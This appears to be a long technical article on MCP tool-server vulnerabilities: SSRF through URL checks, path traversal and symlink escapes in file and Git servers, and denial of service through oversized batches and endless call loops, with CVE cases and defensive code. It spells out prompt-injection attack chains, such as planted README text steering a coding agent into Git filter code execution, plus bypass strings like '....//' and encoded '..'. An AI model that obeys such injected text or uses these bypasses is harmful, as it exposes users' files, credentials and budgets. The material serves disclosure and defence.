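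The CKAN MCP Server, which connects agents to open-data portals, already had a filter that was added after an earlier SSRF report. The filter blocked the name `localhost` and recognised ordinary IP addresses, but it missed `ip6-localhost`, an alias that some systems use for the same machine. A URL with that alias passed as an ordinary host name, and the server connected to itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* lists 0.4.106 as the fixed version.

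The URL check in Open-WebSearch, a search server for agents, did not recognise internal addresses written in IPv6, the newer and longer form of internet address, because URLs put them in square brackets. The check also did not look up host names, so a harmless-looking name could point to an internal address. Callers received the internal service's full reply. The maintainers fixed both gaps in version 2.1.7, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-42260* (2026).

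The second gap is easier to exploit because anyone who owns a domain can point it to a private address, and some public DNS services let anyone do this by typing in a name. The search server mcp-searxng compared each host name with a blocklist but never looked up its address, so it let such domains through. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) labels this attack DNS rebinding, although the attack doesn't require changing the address the name points to.

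Even a server that looks up the name can call an internal address if it follows redirects. A redirect is a web server's response that gives a new address instead of a page, and many HTTP clients go to that address automatically. An attacker can therefore supply a URL on a public site they own, which passes the check, and have the site redirect the client to the metadata service. Besides Google's Toolbox, the AI agent OpenClaw had this flaw in its plugin download function, according to Bishop Fox.

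DNS rebinding exploits the time between the check and the connection. The attacker runs the DNS server for a domain and can give a different answer for each lookup. The tool server looks up the name, receives a public address and approves it. It then passes the original URL to its HTTP client, which looks up the name again to connect. This time the attacker's DNS server returns a private address, and the client connects to it. The attacker sets a very short lifetime on the first answer so that the client won't reuse it.

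Rebinding can also target the tool server. Pluto Security demonstrated this on the official MCP server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The attack starts when a developer who runs the server on their own machine opens the attacker's web page. The page's domain first leads to the attacker's site and is then rebound to the developer's machine. Browsers let a page read replies from its own domain, which they identify by name, so the page can now send requests to the MCP server and read its replies. In Pluto Security's test, the page listed the server's tools and read the names of the projects that the server's stored token could access.

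The flaw didn't involve a URL argument, so this wasn't SSRF through a tool call, and checking outgoing addresses wouldn't have prevented it. Pluto Security rates the flaw's severity 8.3. CircleCI fixed it in version 0.17.0 by checking each incoming request's `Host` header, which contains the name the browser used to reach the server, and its `Origin` header, which contains the site the page came from. The server rejects the request if either is unrecognized.

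### A check that covers these cases

A tool server can prevent these failures by checking the address it will actually connect to before every request it makes.

1. If the tool needs only certain sites, accept only their host names. Compare the whole name, because a search for `example.com` anywhere in the URL would also accept an attacker's domain that contains those letters.
2. Accept only the schemes `http` and `https`. The scheme is the part of a URL before the colon.
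3. Look up the host name and collect all the IP addresses it returns.
4. Refuse the request if any of these addresses is private, loopback or link-local, however it is written.
5. Connect to one of the addresses that passed, without looking up the name again.
6. Turn off automatic redirects. If the reply is a redirect, start again at step 1 with the new URL, and give up after a fixed number of redirects.

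The allowlist in step 1 is the strongest measure and the only one that would also stop the third call in the mcp-webresearch example, which sends the credentials to a public site. The other steps are still necessary because a permitted site may contain a page that redirects elsewhere, as in Google's case. An operator who wants the tool to reach a particular internal site can add an exception for that site's address and leave the rest of the internal network blocked.

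Step 2 matters because some HTTP libraries and converters accept more than web addresses. According to Bishop Fox, Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to Markdown, accepted `file://` addresses and read files from its own disk. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that the server would also fetch data from the metadata service, although Microsoft disputed that this put customers at significant risk.

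In outline, the procedure fits into one function:

```python
def fetch(url):
    for attempt in range(MAX_REDIRECTS + 1):
        scheme, host = split(url)
        if ALLOWED_HOSTS and host not in ALLOWED_HOSTS:
            raise Refused("host is not on the allowlist")
        if scheme not in {"http", "https"}:
            raise Refused("scheme")
        addresses = look_up(host)
        if not addresses or any(is_internal(a) for a in addresses):
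            raise Refused("no public address")
        reply = get(url, connect_to=addresses[0], redirects=False)
        if not reply.is_redirect:
            return reply
        url = make_absolute(reply.location, base=url)
    raise Refused("too many redirects")
```

The difficult parts are `is_internal`, which has to recognise every form of a forbidden address, and `connect_to`, which many HTTP libraries don't offer as a simple option.

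### How Pydantic AI implements it

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, has a `safe_download` function that follows steps 2 to 6. It has no allowlist because it is a general downloader. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts an early 2026 version of the code.

The function first rejects any scheme other than `http` and `https`. If the host is a name, the function looks up all its addresses. It checks each address against a list of blocked ranges, which includes private networks, loopback and link-local addresses, and a range that internet providers share among customers, where Alibaba Cloud keeps its metadata service. If any address is blocked, the function refuses the request, even if the name also has a public address. It treats any address it can't parse as private.

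To prevent DNS rebinding, the function replaces the host name in the URL with the first address it has checked. One machine often serves many sites and needs to know which one the client wants, so the function sends the original name in the `Host` header. For `https`, it also uses the original name when it sets up the encrypted connection, so that the site's certificate still matches. Without this, a developer might turn off certificate checks to make the connection work.

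The function handles redirects itself. It works out each new URL, including relative ones that give only a path, and repeats all the checks. It stops after ten redirects by default and sets a 30-second request timeout.

Developers sometimes need to download from their own network, so an application can pass the option `allow-local`, which turns off the block on private addresses. Metadata services are supposed to stay blocked even then. The early version checked for them by comparing the address with three fixed strings, one of them `169.254.169.254`, so it could miss a metadata address written in another form.

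Networks moving from IPv4 to IPv6 use several schemes to embed an IPv4 address in an IPv6 address. An attacker could write the metadata address in one of these forms, which did not match any of the three entries. With `allow-local` on, the function also skipped the private-address check, so on some networks the request reached the metadata service. OSV's *CVE-2026-46678* lists versions 1.56.0 to 1.98.0 as affected and describes the flaw as an incomplete fix for an earlier one.

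The next fix decoded three of these forms before the comparison, but not the others. OSV's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) records a second bypass, rated 6.8, which worked in versions up to 1.101.0. According to Corgea's *CVE-2026-48782*, the following fix extracts the IPv4 address from every standard transition form and checks it against both the metadata list and the private ranges. It also covers metadata addresses from more cloud providers. For older versions, Corgea advises developers not to use `allow-local` on any URL that untrusted input could influence. That includes URLs in an agent's tool arguments.

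Even a design that handled redirects and rebinding correctly needed two more fixes to its address list. Most tool server developers would do better to use a maintained library than write their own, but they still need to install its updates.

Laravel, a PHP web framework, now uses nearly the same design in its AI software kit. Version 1.0.0 of the kit fetched files that users attached to a chat by URL, without validating the URLs. The server passed the result to the model, so internal data could appear in the model's answer. Barnes (2026) describes the fix, released in version 1.0.1, in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*. The new version accepts only web addresses, blocks private address ranges and one of the IPv6 forms that embed an IPv4 address, checks each redirect, and connects only to the addresses it has checked. Laravel's advisory rates the flaw 5.3. The flaw had no CVE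 identifier when Barnes wrote, so companies that rely on scanning for CVE entries could have missed it.

Syed's Internet-Draft is stricter about redirects and recommends that servers not follow them by default. This causes few problems for a tool that calls one known service, but a tool that reads public pages would fail on many ordinary links, since sites commonly redirect old addresses to new ones.

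A browser tool such as mcp-webresearch can't rely on a function like `safe_download`, because the browser looks up names, follows redirects and loads images and scripts on its own, and any of these can start a request that the tool's code never checked. Checking the URL in `visit_page` would stop the plain metadata request in the example, but a redirect or DNS rebinding could still get past it. The operator can prevent this by sending all the browser's traffic through a proxy that checks every connection.

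## Reported cases: file paths that leave the permitted folder

The operator of a file server usually names one folder, the root, when starting the server, and its tools should never touch anything outside that folder. Suppose the root is `/srv/data`. If the model passes the path `reports/may.txt` to a tool, the server appends it to the root and opens `/srv/data/reports/may.txt`. If injected text makes the model pass `../../etc/passwd` instead, each `..` moves up one folder, so the operating system opens `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Unix machine's user accounts.

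An attacker can also escape the permitted folder without `..` by getting the model to write an absolute path, which starts at the root of the file system. Python's path library joins `/data` and `/etc/passwd` into `/etc/passwd`, because an absolute part replaces everything before it. The *path_security* documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official Python library warns server developers about this.

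### Reading a file and writing one

When a tool reads a file, the contents go into the model's context, and the attacker still needs another call to get them out, as in the theft of Copilot's access token. The server mcp-memory-keeper, which saves an agent's notes between sessions, had an import tool that accepted any path on the disk. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54561* (2026), the tool imported entire JSON files, including credential files. Any other file caused a parsing error that quoted the file's first bytes. The server returned this error to the caller, so even a failed import could reveal a password at the top of a settings file. GitLab describes a prompt-injected agent as the realistic threat.

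Writing outside the permitted folder is worse than reading because computers run some files automatically. For example, a shell start-up script runs whenever the user opens a terminal. An attacker who can overwrite that script can run commands without finding a secret or sending anything out, even if the file tool can't run programs.

In *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, Beber demonstrated this on a Mac with MCP's reference Filesystem server. macOS keeps a folder of settings files called Launch Agents, each of which names a program to start when the user logs in. Beber used the server to add one that opened Calculator at the next login. An attacker could have named a malicious program instead, and it would have run with the user's permissions.

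### Checks that compare text

The Filesystem server did have a check, and Beber had to get past it. Before opening a path, the server tested whether the path's text began with the text of a permitted folder. With `/srv/data` permitted, `/srv/data/may.txt` passed. So did `/srv/data-old/may.txt`, which is in a different folder whose name merely starts with the same letters:

```python
"/srv/data-old/may.txt".startswith("/srv/data")   # True
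```

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists this flaw in its record *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). The security blog Embrace The Red found it independently, and its post *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of a user who permits `/mnt/finance/data` and unknowingly opens `/mnt/finance/data-archived` as well. People often name folders this way, and an archive is probably as sensitive as the folder it came from.

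Beber reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. The new function requires a path separator after the root's name, according to Miggo's patch analysis, *CVE-2025-53110*. The server now refuses `/srv/data-old/may.txt` because that path does not begin with `/srv/data/`.

Nine months later, a user of the vulnerability database VulDB reported the same error in an unrelated project, filesystem-mcp-server. VulDB's *Submit #803495* (2026) explains that the server converted the requested path to an absolute one, which removed any `..`, and then checked only whether it began with the text of the permitted path. With the default root, the operator's home directory, permission for `/home/alice` also covered `/home/alice_backup`. The same function guarded reading, writing, deleting, moving and copying, so the error exposed all of them. The maintainer fixed the function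 in version 1.1.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026).

The check in code-mcp, which gives agents access to a programming project, avoided the prefix error by testing whether the project's folder was among the requested path's parent folders. But VulDB's *Enviar #807751* (2026) reports that code-mcp prepared the path with Python's `absolute()`, which leaves `..` in place. If the project is in `/srv/data`, an attacker can supply `/srv/data/../outside.txt`. This path passes because its parents, taken from the text alone, include `/srv/data`. The operating system then follows the `..` and opens `/srv/outside.txt`.

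A working check has to resolve `..` and then compare whole folder names. filesystem-mcp-server resolved `..` but compared the paths as text, and code-mcp compared whole folder names without resolving `..`. When INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7811* (2026) appeared in May, the code-mcp project had not responded to the report, and the record lists no fixed version.

### Symbolic links

A path can pass any comparison of names and still lead outside the root if it contains a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to another location. If `/srv/data/notes` is a link to `/etc`, then `/srv/data/notes/passwd` looks harmless but opens `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts. The server has to use the operating system to resolve the path to its actual location.

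The Filesystem server did ask, and it got the right answer. It then discarded that answer because of a mistake in its error handling, which OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records as a separate flaw. In outline, the code worked like this:

```text
try:
    target = real location of path
    if target is outside the root: raise an error
    return target
on any error:
    if the folder containing path is inside the root:
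        return path
```

The last three lines handle new files. Looking up the real location of a file that doesn't exist yet causes an error, so the server catches the error and checks the folder that will contain the file. But the refusal two lines earlier is also an error, so when a link led outside the permitted folder, the server caught the refusal and checked the folder containing the link. That folder was permitted, so the server returned the original path, and the file operation followed the link.

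Beber combined the two flaws to read `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may act as administrator, by creating a folder whose name began with the permitted folder's name and placing a link in it. The attacker here was a second, less privileged user on the same machine, who made the link with an ordinary shell command. The server functions that Beber lists can read, write and list files and create folders, but they cannot create links. An attacker relying on injected text would therefore need an existing link, perhaps in a shared folder or a downloaded repository.

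Claude, the model in Beber's test, compared the folder it had opened with the list of permitted ones and said the access might be a security vulnerability, but it noticed this only after the server had let it in.

Mastra, a framework for building agents, had a related problem in its documentation server. The server rejected a path that led outside its folder, but then used that path to search for similar ones to suggest. GCVE's *GHSA-xh92-rqrq-227v* explains that the resulting error message listed folders outside the documentation, and that an attacker could cause this through prompt injection in a coding assistant. A server has to end the call when it refuses a value, and its error message shouldn't contain anything it looked up with that value.

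A correct path check can also fail to protect files if it is run only once. In September 2026, Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, tested a file server advertised as giving users sandboxed access. Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, placed a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it, then requested a file through the link. The reading tool blocked the request, but the search tool returned the file's text when given the permitted folder and a search word. The search tool had checked only the folder where the search began, then followed every link it found inside.

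Eve also looked at several other file servers and concluded that the error was not widespread. The current reference Filesystem server checks the real location of each entry during a search, and two of the others did much the same. The maintainer had not replied when the report went public, but that was only about a day after Eve first wrote to them.

### A project that repaired one tool at a time

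The program knowns gives coding agents tools for a project's documents, notes and source code. OSV's *CVE-2026-30633* (2026) describes path traversal in two of these tools, `get_doc` and `update_doc`, in version 0.11.4. The maintainers fixed both tools. In September 2026, researchers disclosed three more path traversal flaws in knowns, all present until version 0.30.0.

In the first case, the tools for documents and notes did not validate paths. VulnCheck's *knowns before 0.30.0 Path Traversal via MCP doc and memory tools* explains that an attacker could read, create, overwrite and delete Markdown files outside the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-86439* (2026) identifies the two storage modules responsible. Access to Markdown files alone is still a risk, because many coding assistants take standing instructions from a Markdown file in each project. An attacker who overwrote such a file could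 presumably inject text into every later session on that project.

The second flaw, in the source code editing tool `code.replace`, had no such restriction. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-86541* (2026), an attacker could overwrite any file, including shell start-up scripts and SSH configuration, which controls remote logins.

The third was in the program's web interface. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86775* (2026) describes a function that removed slashes from both ends of a path, and the `.md` suffix, but didn't remove `../`. The server then joined the result to its documents folder without checking that the final path stayed inside it. By default, the web interface accepted requests from the whole network without a login, so an attacker could exploit the flaw without an injected agent.

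Version 0.30.0 fixed all three, but the search tool `code.find` still accepted paths outside the project in version 0.33.0, according to VulnCheck's *knowns through 0.33.0 Path Traversal via code.find MCP tool*, which lists no fixed version. JPMorgan's second fetching tool similarly lacked a check.

### MCP's reference Git server

Git is the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and a repository is a folder that Git tracks. MCP's reference Git server lets an agent run Git commands. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes three flaws that the company found in the server in 2025.

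An operator could start the server with `--repository` to restrict it to one repository. Every tool call also named a repository in its `repo_path` argument. The server never checked `repo_path` against the `--repository` setting, so the model could name any repository on the machine (CVE-2025-68145).

The `git_init` tool, which turns a folder into a Git repository, accepted any folder (CVE-2025-68143). An attacker could get the agent to run it on the folder that holds the user's SSH keys and then use the other Git tools to load the files there into the model's context.

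The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was in `git_diff`, which compares versions of the code. The server passed the tool's `target` argument, which should name a version, straight to the Git program. Git treats anything that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the output to a file the caller chooses. An attacker could therefore overwrite any file the server could write to with the output of the comparison, which is usually empty.

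An attacker can exploit all three flaws by planting instructions in a repository's README file or in an issue that a developer later asks a coding assistant about. Cyata notes that the Git server alone could put files into the model's context but could not send them anywhere.

To run code, Cyata combined the Git server with a file-writing tool, either the Filesystem server or the code editor's built-in tool. A repository's settings can include a command, called a filter, that Git runs on files when the user adds them. In Cyata's attack, the agent creates a repository in a folder it is allowed to write to, uses the file-writing tool to put a filter in the settings, and then asks the Git server to add a file, which makes Git run the attacker's command.

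In this attack, the Filesystem server writes ordinary text to a permitted folder, so an operator who reviewed it alone would have no reason to object. Cyata advises operators to examine which servers run together, and says most coding setups at the time had at least one tool that could write files.

Anthropic first marked Cyata's report of June 2025 as merely informative. Cyata sent a second report with the `git_diff` flaw and the code execution, and Anthropic accepted it in September. The three fixes take different approaches:

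- Anthropic removed `git_init` altogether, since the server should only work on existing repositories (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) gives this reason).
- The server now rejects a `target` that begins with a hyphen and asks Git to confirm that the value names a real version, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes.
- For `repo_path`, the server resolves both the configured repository and the requested one, following links, and checks that the second lies within the first. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes this check.

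Removing `git_init` probably doesn't prevent the filter attack in every setup. If the file tool can write inside an existing repository, it may be able to change that repository's settings. Blocking all writes to Git's settings folder would prevent this.

These fixes also left out the list of files passed to the `git_add` tool. The server did not check that those files were inside the repository. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2630* explains that an injected agent could add a private file from elsewhere on the disk, commit it and push it to a remote server. The server had been using a Python library that didn't enforce the repository's boundary. The fix uses the Git program instead, which does enforce it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) dates the advisory to February, two months after the other fixes.

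The Hacker News (2026) quotes Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, who argues that developers are expected to copy this server and that its flaws reflect on the whole MCP ecosystem. The prefix error appeared in both the Filesystem server and filesystem-mcp-server, but the first is written for Node.js and the second in Python, so two developers probably made the same mistake separately.

| Server and flaw | What an attacker could do | CVSS 4.0 score | Fixed in | Source |
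|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem, CVE-2025-53110 | Read and write in folders with a similar name | 7.3 | 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 | INCIBE |
| Filesystem, CVE-2025-53109 | Read and write anywhere, through a link | 7.3 | 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 | OSV |
| filesystem-mcp-server, CVE-2026-7400 | Read, write and delete in folders with a similar name | 5.5 | 1.1.0 | INCIBE |
| code-mcp, CVE-2026-7811 | Read and write outside the project | 5.5 | None listed | INCIBE |
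| knowns, CVE-2026-86439 | Read, write and delete Markdown files | 8.7 | 0.30.0 | VulnCheck |
| knowns, CVE-2026-86541 | Overwrite any file | 7.2 | 0.30.0 | OSV |
| knowns, `code.find` | Read source files anywhere | 7.1 | None listed | VulnCheck |
| Git, CVE-2025-68143 | Create a repository in any folder | 6.5 | 2025.9.25 | The Hacker News |
| Git, CVE-2025-68144 | Overwrite any file | 6.4 | 2025.12.18 | The Hacker News |
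| Git, CVE-2025-68145 | Use other repositories | 6.3 | 2025.12.18 | The Hacker News |
| Git, CVE-2026-27735 | Add outside files to a repository | 6.4 | 2026.1.14 | OSV |

The scores are a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. The same prefix error scored 7.3 in one server and 5.5 in another. In knowns, the flaw limited to Markdown files scored higher than the one that let an attacker overwrite start-up scripts, although overwriting those scripts leads much more directly to running code.

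### A check that resolves the path first

A server can avoid the errors in these cases with four steps.

1. Refuse the argument if it is an absolute path, and otherwise join it to the permitted root.
2. Have the operating system resolve both the root and the joined path, so that no links or `..` remain.
3. Compare the two paths one whole component at a time, and refuse the request unless the path begins with every component of the root.
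4. Open the file in a way that prevents anyone from swapping it between the check and the use.

MCP's Python library has a function, `safe_join`, that carries out the first three. A shortened version looks like this:

```python
def path_inside(root, argument):
    if "\0" in argument or is_absolute_path(argument):
        raise Refused("not a plain relative path")
    root = Path(root).resolve()
    target = (root / argument).resolve()
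    if not target.is_relative_to(root):
        raise Refused("outside the permitted folder")
    return target
```

The first test also rejects null bytes, which Python accepts in a path but the operating system does not. `is_absolute_path` has to recognise Windows forms such as `C:\` as well as a leading slash. `resolve` follows links and removes `..`. It accepts a file that doesn't exist yet, so this code doesn't need the fallback that undid the Filesystem server's check. `is_relative_to` compares path components, so `data-old` doesn't match `data`.

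With the root `/srv/data`, the argument `../data-old/may.txt` resolves to `/srv/data-old/may.txt`. The resolved path's first component, `srv`, matches the root's, but its second is `data-old` instead of `data`, so the function refuses it.

The library automatically applies a path-safety policy to MCP resources, as Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety* explains. Tools are a separate feature, so the author of a file tool should call `safe_join` explicitly.

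The server should call `safe_join` each time before it opens a file, including for each entry of a recursive search. Checking only the arguments named `path` would miss a path inside another value, such as the URL in lanhu-mcp.

### Between the check and the use

Step 4 deals with the same weakness that DNS rebinding exploits. `safe_join` returns a path that was safe at the moment of the check. If the tool opens that path by name, the operating system looks it up again, and someone may have replaced one of its folders with a link since the check. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The attacker needs to change files inside the root at the right moment, so the risk is greatest where other users or programs can write there, or where the agent also has a shell tool.

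The documentation for `safe_join` mentions the race and recommends either opening the file with `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the open fail if the file is a symbolic link, or using the operating system's own path confinement. `O_NOFOLLOW` is the weaker choice because it applies only to the last component of the path, so the open still succeeds if a folder earlier in the path has been replaced with a link.

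Letting the operating system check the path and open the file in one operation is safer. On Linux, the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` setting of the system call `openat2` opens a file only if the whole lookup stays below a given folder. neild (2025) proposed using this setting in the standard library of the Go programming language, in a request to its developers titled *os*. Since version 1.24, Go has offered the type `os.Root` for this purpose. According to the Go Blog, resolving links and then validating the result remains open to a race, and `os.Root` opens files in a traversal-resistant way.

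According to Miggo, the Filesystem server's patch made writing safer in two ways. For a new file, the server now uses a mode that fails if anything with that name already exists, including a link. For an existing file, it writes the new contents to a temporary file and renames that file over the old one. Renaming replaces a link instead of following it, so the link's target is unchanged. Neither method protects against someone swapping the file's parent folder.

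A path check doesn't restrict what another program does when the server runs it on the file, as happened with the Git filters. This is one reason operators also use containers and read-only folders.

### Why deleting `../` doesn't work

An attacker can use `....//` to defeat a filter that removes every `../` from the argument in a single pass. The filter deletes the `../` in the middle, and the characters on either side join to form a new `../`.

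Repeating the deletion until nothing changes would stop that trick but not the others. An absolute path contains no `../`, and neither does a path through a symbolic link. Windows also accepts a backslash as a separator, so `..\` works there too. If the tool decodes the argument after filtering it, the dots or the slash can be URL-encoded, as in `..%2F` or `%2E%2E/`. For this reason, the Python library checks resource addresses after decoding them, as Model Context Protocol's *URI templates* describes.

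Deletion can also make the tool open the wrong file for an honest user. The path `drafts/../plan.txt` means `plan.txt` in the root, but deletion changes it to `drafts/plan.txt`. Refusing every argument that contains two dots in a row is safer, but it blocks harmless names such as `1.0..2.0`. The library's text check therefore treats `..` as a move up a folder only when it stands alone between separators, and it accepts a path that goes down one folder and back up. But the documentation tells developers to use `safe_join` for file access, because a text check can't detect links.

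### Tools that don't need a path

Many tools can avoid path traversal by accepting a file identifier instead of a path. The server assigns a random code to each file it is allowed to open and stores the codes in a table. When the model sends a code, the server looks it up and refuses the request if the code isn't there. Injected text can still make the model request the wrong file from the table, but it can't specify a file outside it.

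A server with several users must also check on each call whether the caller may use the code, as with a shopping cart identifier. The server should run the path check when it builds the table, because a link in the folder could otherwise add a file from outside it to the table.

This would suit a tool like the document reader in knowns, which only needs Markdown files from one folder. It suits a coding agent less well, because the agent creates new files and uses names such as `src` and `tests` to work out where things are. Its tools therefore have to accept paths and check them.

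## Oversized batches and fan-out: how one call exhausts a server, and the limits that stop it

Even if a tool server checks every URL and path it receives, a single call can cause a denial of service by containing more valid values than the server has memory or time to process. Agents make this easy to cause because an attacker can plant a short sentence, such as a request to check every page of a site, and the model or the server turns it into thousands of operations.

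Injected text can do this in four ways, and the cost falls on different parties.

| Route | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A very long list | 10,000 URLs for a fetching tool | The server, and the websites on the list |
| One item that expands | A network range for a scanning tool | The server, and the network it scans |
| Nested input | A short query with 20 levels of braces | The server, and the service behind it if the query gets that far |
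| A loop of calls | The same status check 200 times | Whoever pays for the model |

The people who bear the load or pay the bill often can't set the limit. A website's operator can't control how many pages a stranger's tool server requests, and a user who pays per token can't inspect the server that keeps requesting more calls.

### A long list in one argument

The MCP server auth-fetch-mcp has a tool that downloads media files. The tool's schema declares `urls` as an array of strings and doesn't limit the number of entries, as the code in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44918* (2026) shows. The advisory concerns SSRF and names a prompt-injected model as a possible caller. If injected text can steer a model to one internal address, it could presumably also make the model list thousands of public ones.

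Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, found this kind of list flaw in an agent with over 80,000 GitHub stars. The agent fetched every URL the model listed, including repeats, and kept each page in memory until it had finished. A user could exhaust the memory by asking the agent to load one large page a thousand times.

AgentDoS, a program that has a language model write ordinary-looking requests and refine the ones that use the most memory or disk space, found the flaw. It discovered 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. The attacker in these tests is a user typing into the chat, and each agent ran on the minimum hardware it required, so a larger machine would take longer to fail. But the code that loops over the list would behave the same way if a planted sentence had produced the list.

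A long list can also make the server flood someone else's website with requests. In January 2025, security researcher Benjamin Flesch disclosed a flaw in a ChatGPT API that accepted a list of links, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025). The API set no maximum and didn't check for duplicates, according to Flesch's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. One request could therefore contain many thousands of links to the same site, and OpenAI's crawler would visit them from many addresses in Microsoft's cloud.

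The attacker sent that request directly, without an agent or a tool call. OpenAI disabled the interface later that month, according to Qrator Labs' *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon*. Qrator Labs suggests treating several links to one domain as a single link. Comparing full URLs would not be enough because, as Flesch points out, there are many ways to write a link to the same site.

### One item that expands

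Limiting a list's length doesn't help if a single entry stands for millions of operations. The security company SOCRadar gives the example of a scanning tool that receives one target, the network range `10.0.0.0/8`, and a request for 10,000 threads. The `/8` means the first 8 of an address's 32 bits are fixed and the other 24 can vary, so the range contains 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, addresses.

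The example also asks for a full UDP scan. If that means trying all 65,536 UDP ports on each address, the call requests about 1.1 trillion probes. At a million probes a second, they would take almost 13 days.

A short URL can also point to a very large file. One agent that Luo and colleagues tested stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to roughly 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could fill the disk by opening one session after another.

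Another agent, SuperAGI, did delete its downloads after each session, but only from its working folder. A file name containing `../` (path traversal) put the download outside that folder, so the clean-up didn't remove it and the file stayed permanently.

### Nested input that doubles at every level

SentinelOne, a security company, publishes purple-mcp, an MCP server through which an agent can query alerts, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The caller can choose which details to receive by passing a `fields` argument, which the server inserts into a GraphQL query. GraphQL uses braces for nesting, so `asset{name}` selects the name of an asset.

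Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NDBADAT0* (2026) describes two problems with how the server handled this argument. The server set no limit on payload size, number of fields, field length or brace depth. Its parser also saved some text twice. On reaching the final closing brace, it saved the text it had just read but left its loop without clearing that text from memory, so the code after the loop saved it again. The server then processed both copies in the same way, so each further level of braces roughly doubled the output.

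At depth *d*, the output grows by a factor of about 2<sup>*d*</sup>:

| Depth | Approximate copies of the innermost field |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Each level takes three input characters, a one-letter name and two braces, so about 60 characters reach depth 20 and produce around a million copies. At ten bytes per copy, the output would be about 10 MB. Ten more levels would add 30 characters and bring the output to about 10 GB, more than many servers can hold in memory.

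Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the flaw by static analysis, examining the code without running it. Anthropic had not reproduced the flaw and published no input that triggers it. Claude rated the severity "high", and the record contains no rating from SentinelOne. Anthropic sent the finding to SentinelOne in February 2026 and made it public on 28 May. SentinelOne released the patched version, 0.7.0, on 25 June.

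Any caller who can use one of the affected tools could exploit the flaw, including a prompt-injected agent. The injected text could plausibly come from security alerts, which can quote file names or commands that an intruder chose.

Correcting the parser would stop the doubling, but a depth limit would also keep it small. With at most five levels, even the faulty parser would have produced about 32 copies. A depth limit is useful even when the parser seems correct, because it reduces the damage from errors nobody has found yet.

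Matching even a small input against a pattern can take excessive computation. Up to version 1.25.1, MCP's official TypeScript library built a search pattern with one repetition inside another. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-0621*, a crafted resource address could make the program try so many ways to match the pattern that the server stopped responding.

### An agent that keeps calling

A loop of calls can be expensive even if each call is small and valid, because there are so many of them. Most of the cost usually falls on whoever pays for the model, which has to run again after each result.

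Agents can get into such loops without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents with access to email, Discord and a file system, and reports that they readily answered harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. It also cites earlier work in which prompt injection caused endless loops of actions with a success rate of over 80%.

Contradictory instructions can have the same effect. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack in which a tool's description included an instruction to refresh the session immediately after connecting to a database. The refresh invalidated the connection, so the next step failed and the agent started again. The loop was worse for an agent that automatically rewrote and reran its own code, because a person had fewer chances to interrupt it between attempts.

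Several experiments in 2026 measured how much an attacker can increase an agent's resource use while the agent still completes its task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made ordinary MCP servers malicious by changing only their text. The altered server required the model to write a long sequence of values in each call, replied with a progress notice, and requested the next part. It returned the real result only after a set number of calls.

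The tests covered six models and 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. The attack raised average output to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which had used only 87 tokens per query with non-malicious servers. The attack also slowed other users' normal work by about half when both ran on the same graphics processors.

The attacker in that experiment controlled the whole tool server. In most of the tests in *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the tool's name and description were accurate, and the attacker controlled only the results, which contained padding and a request to fetch the next page. A malicious web page returned by a legitimate fetching server could contain the same things.

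The cost grows quickly because the conversation that the host sends back after each call keeps getting longer. The model reads the first result again on every later turn, the second result on every turn after that, and so on. If each result has *T* tokens and the model runs *N* times, the results add this many input tokens:

*T* × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

If each result is 1,000 tokens, 10 runs add 45,000 tokens and 20 runs add 190,000. Doubling the number of runs roughly quadruples this part of the bill.

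In 243 test sessions across six families of models, a session's total input reached up to 14,293 times the input of its first model call. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive honest one. Any long session would have a high input ratio, because the ratio compares the whole session with its own first call. When Zhang and colleagues limited attack and honest sessions to the same four turns, constant padding raised the cost by only 25% with one provider and 31% with another. Most of the added cost therefore seems to come from keeping the agent running, which a limit on the number of calls can prevent.

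In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) kept agents running with a tool that returned accurate results. Their attacker is a customer of a company that sells access to an agent for a flat subscription. The customer submits a tool that reports whether a directory has finished synchronising, then asks the agent to create a chat channel and confirm that synchronisation is complete. While other updates keep arriving, the tool returns "pending", so the agent checks again.

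On this task, Qwen3.8-27B made 200 calls instead of 5 in all three repetitions and stopped only because it reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 made 26 calls, but on another set of tasks its requests rose from 29 to about 2,700. The agents completed the original task every time, and the company running them paid for the extra calls. Five commercial and open-source scanners raised no alerts on the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues submitted to them.

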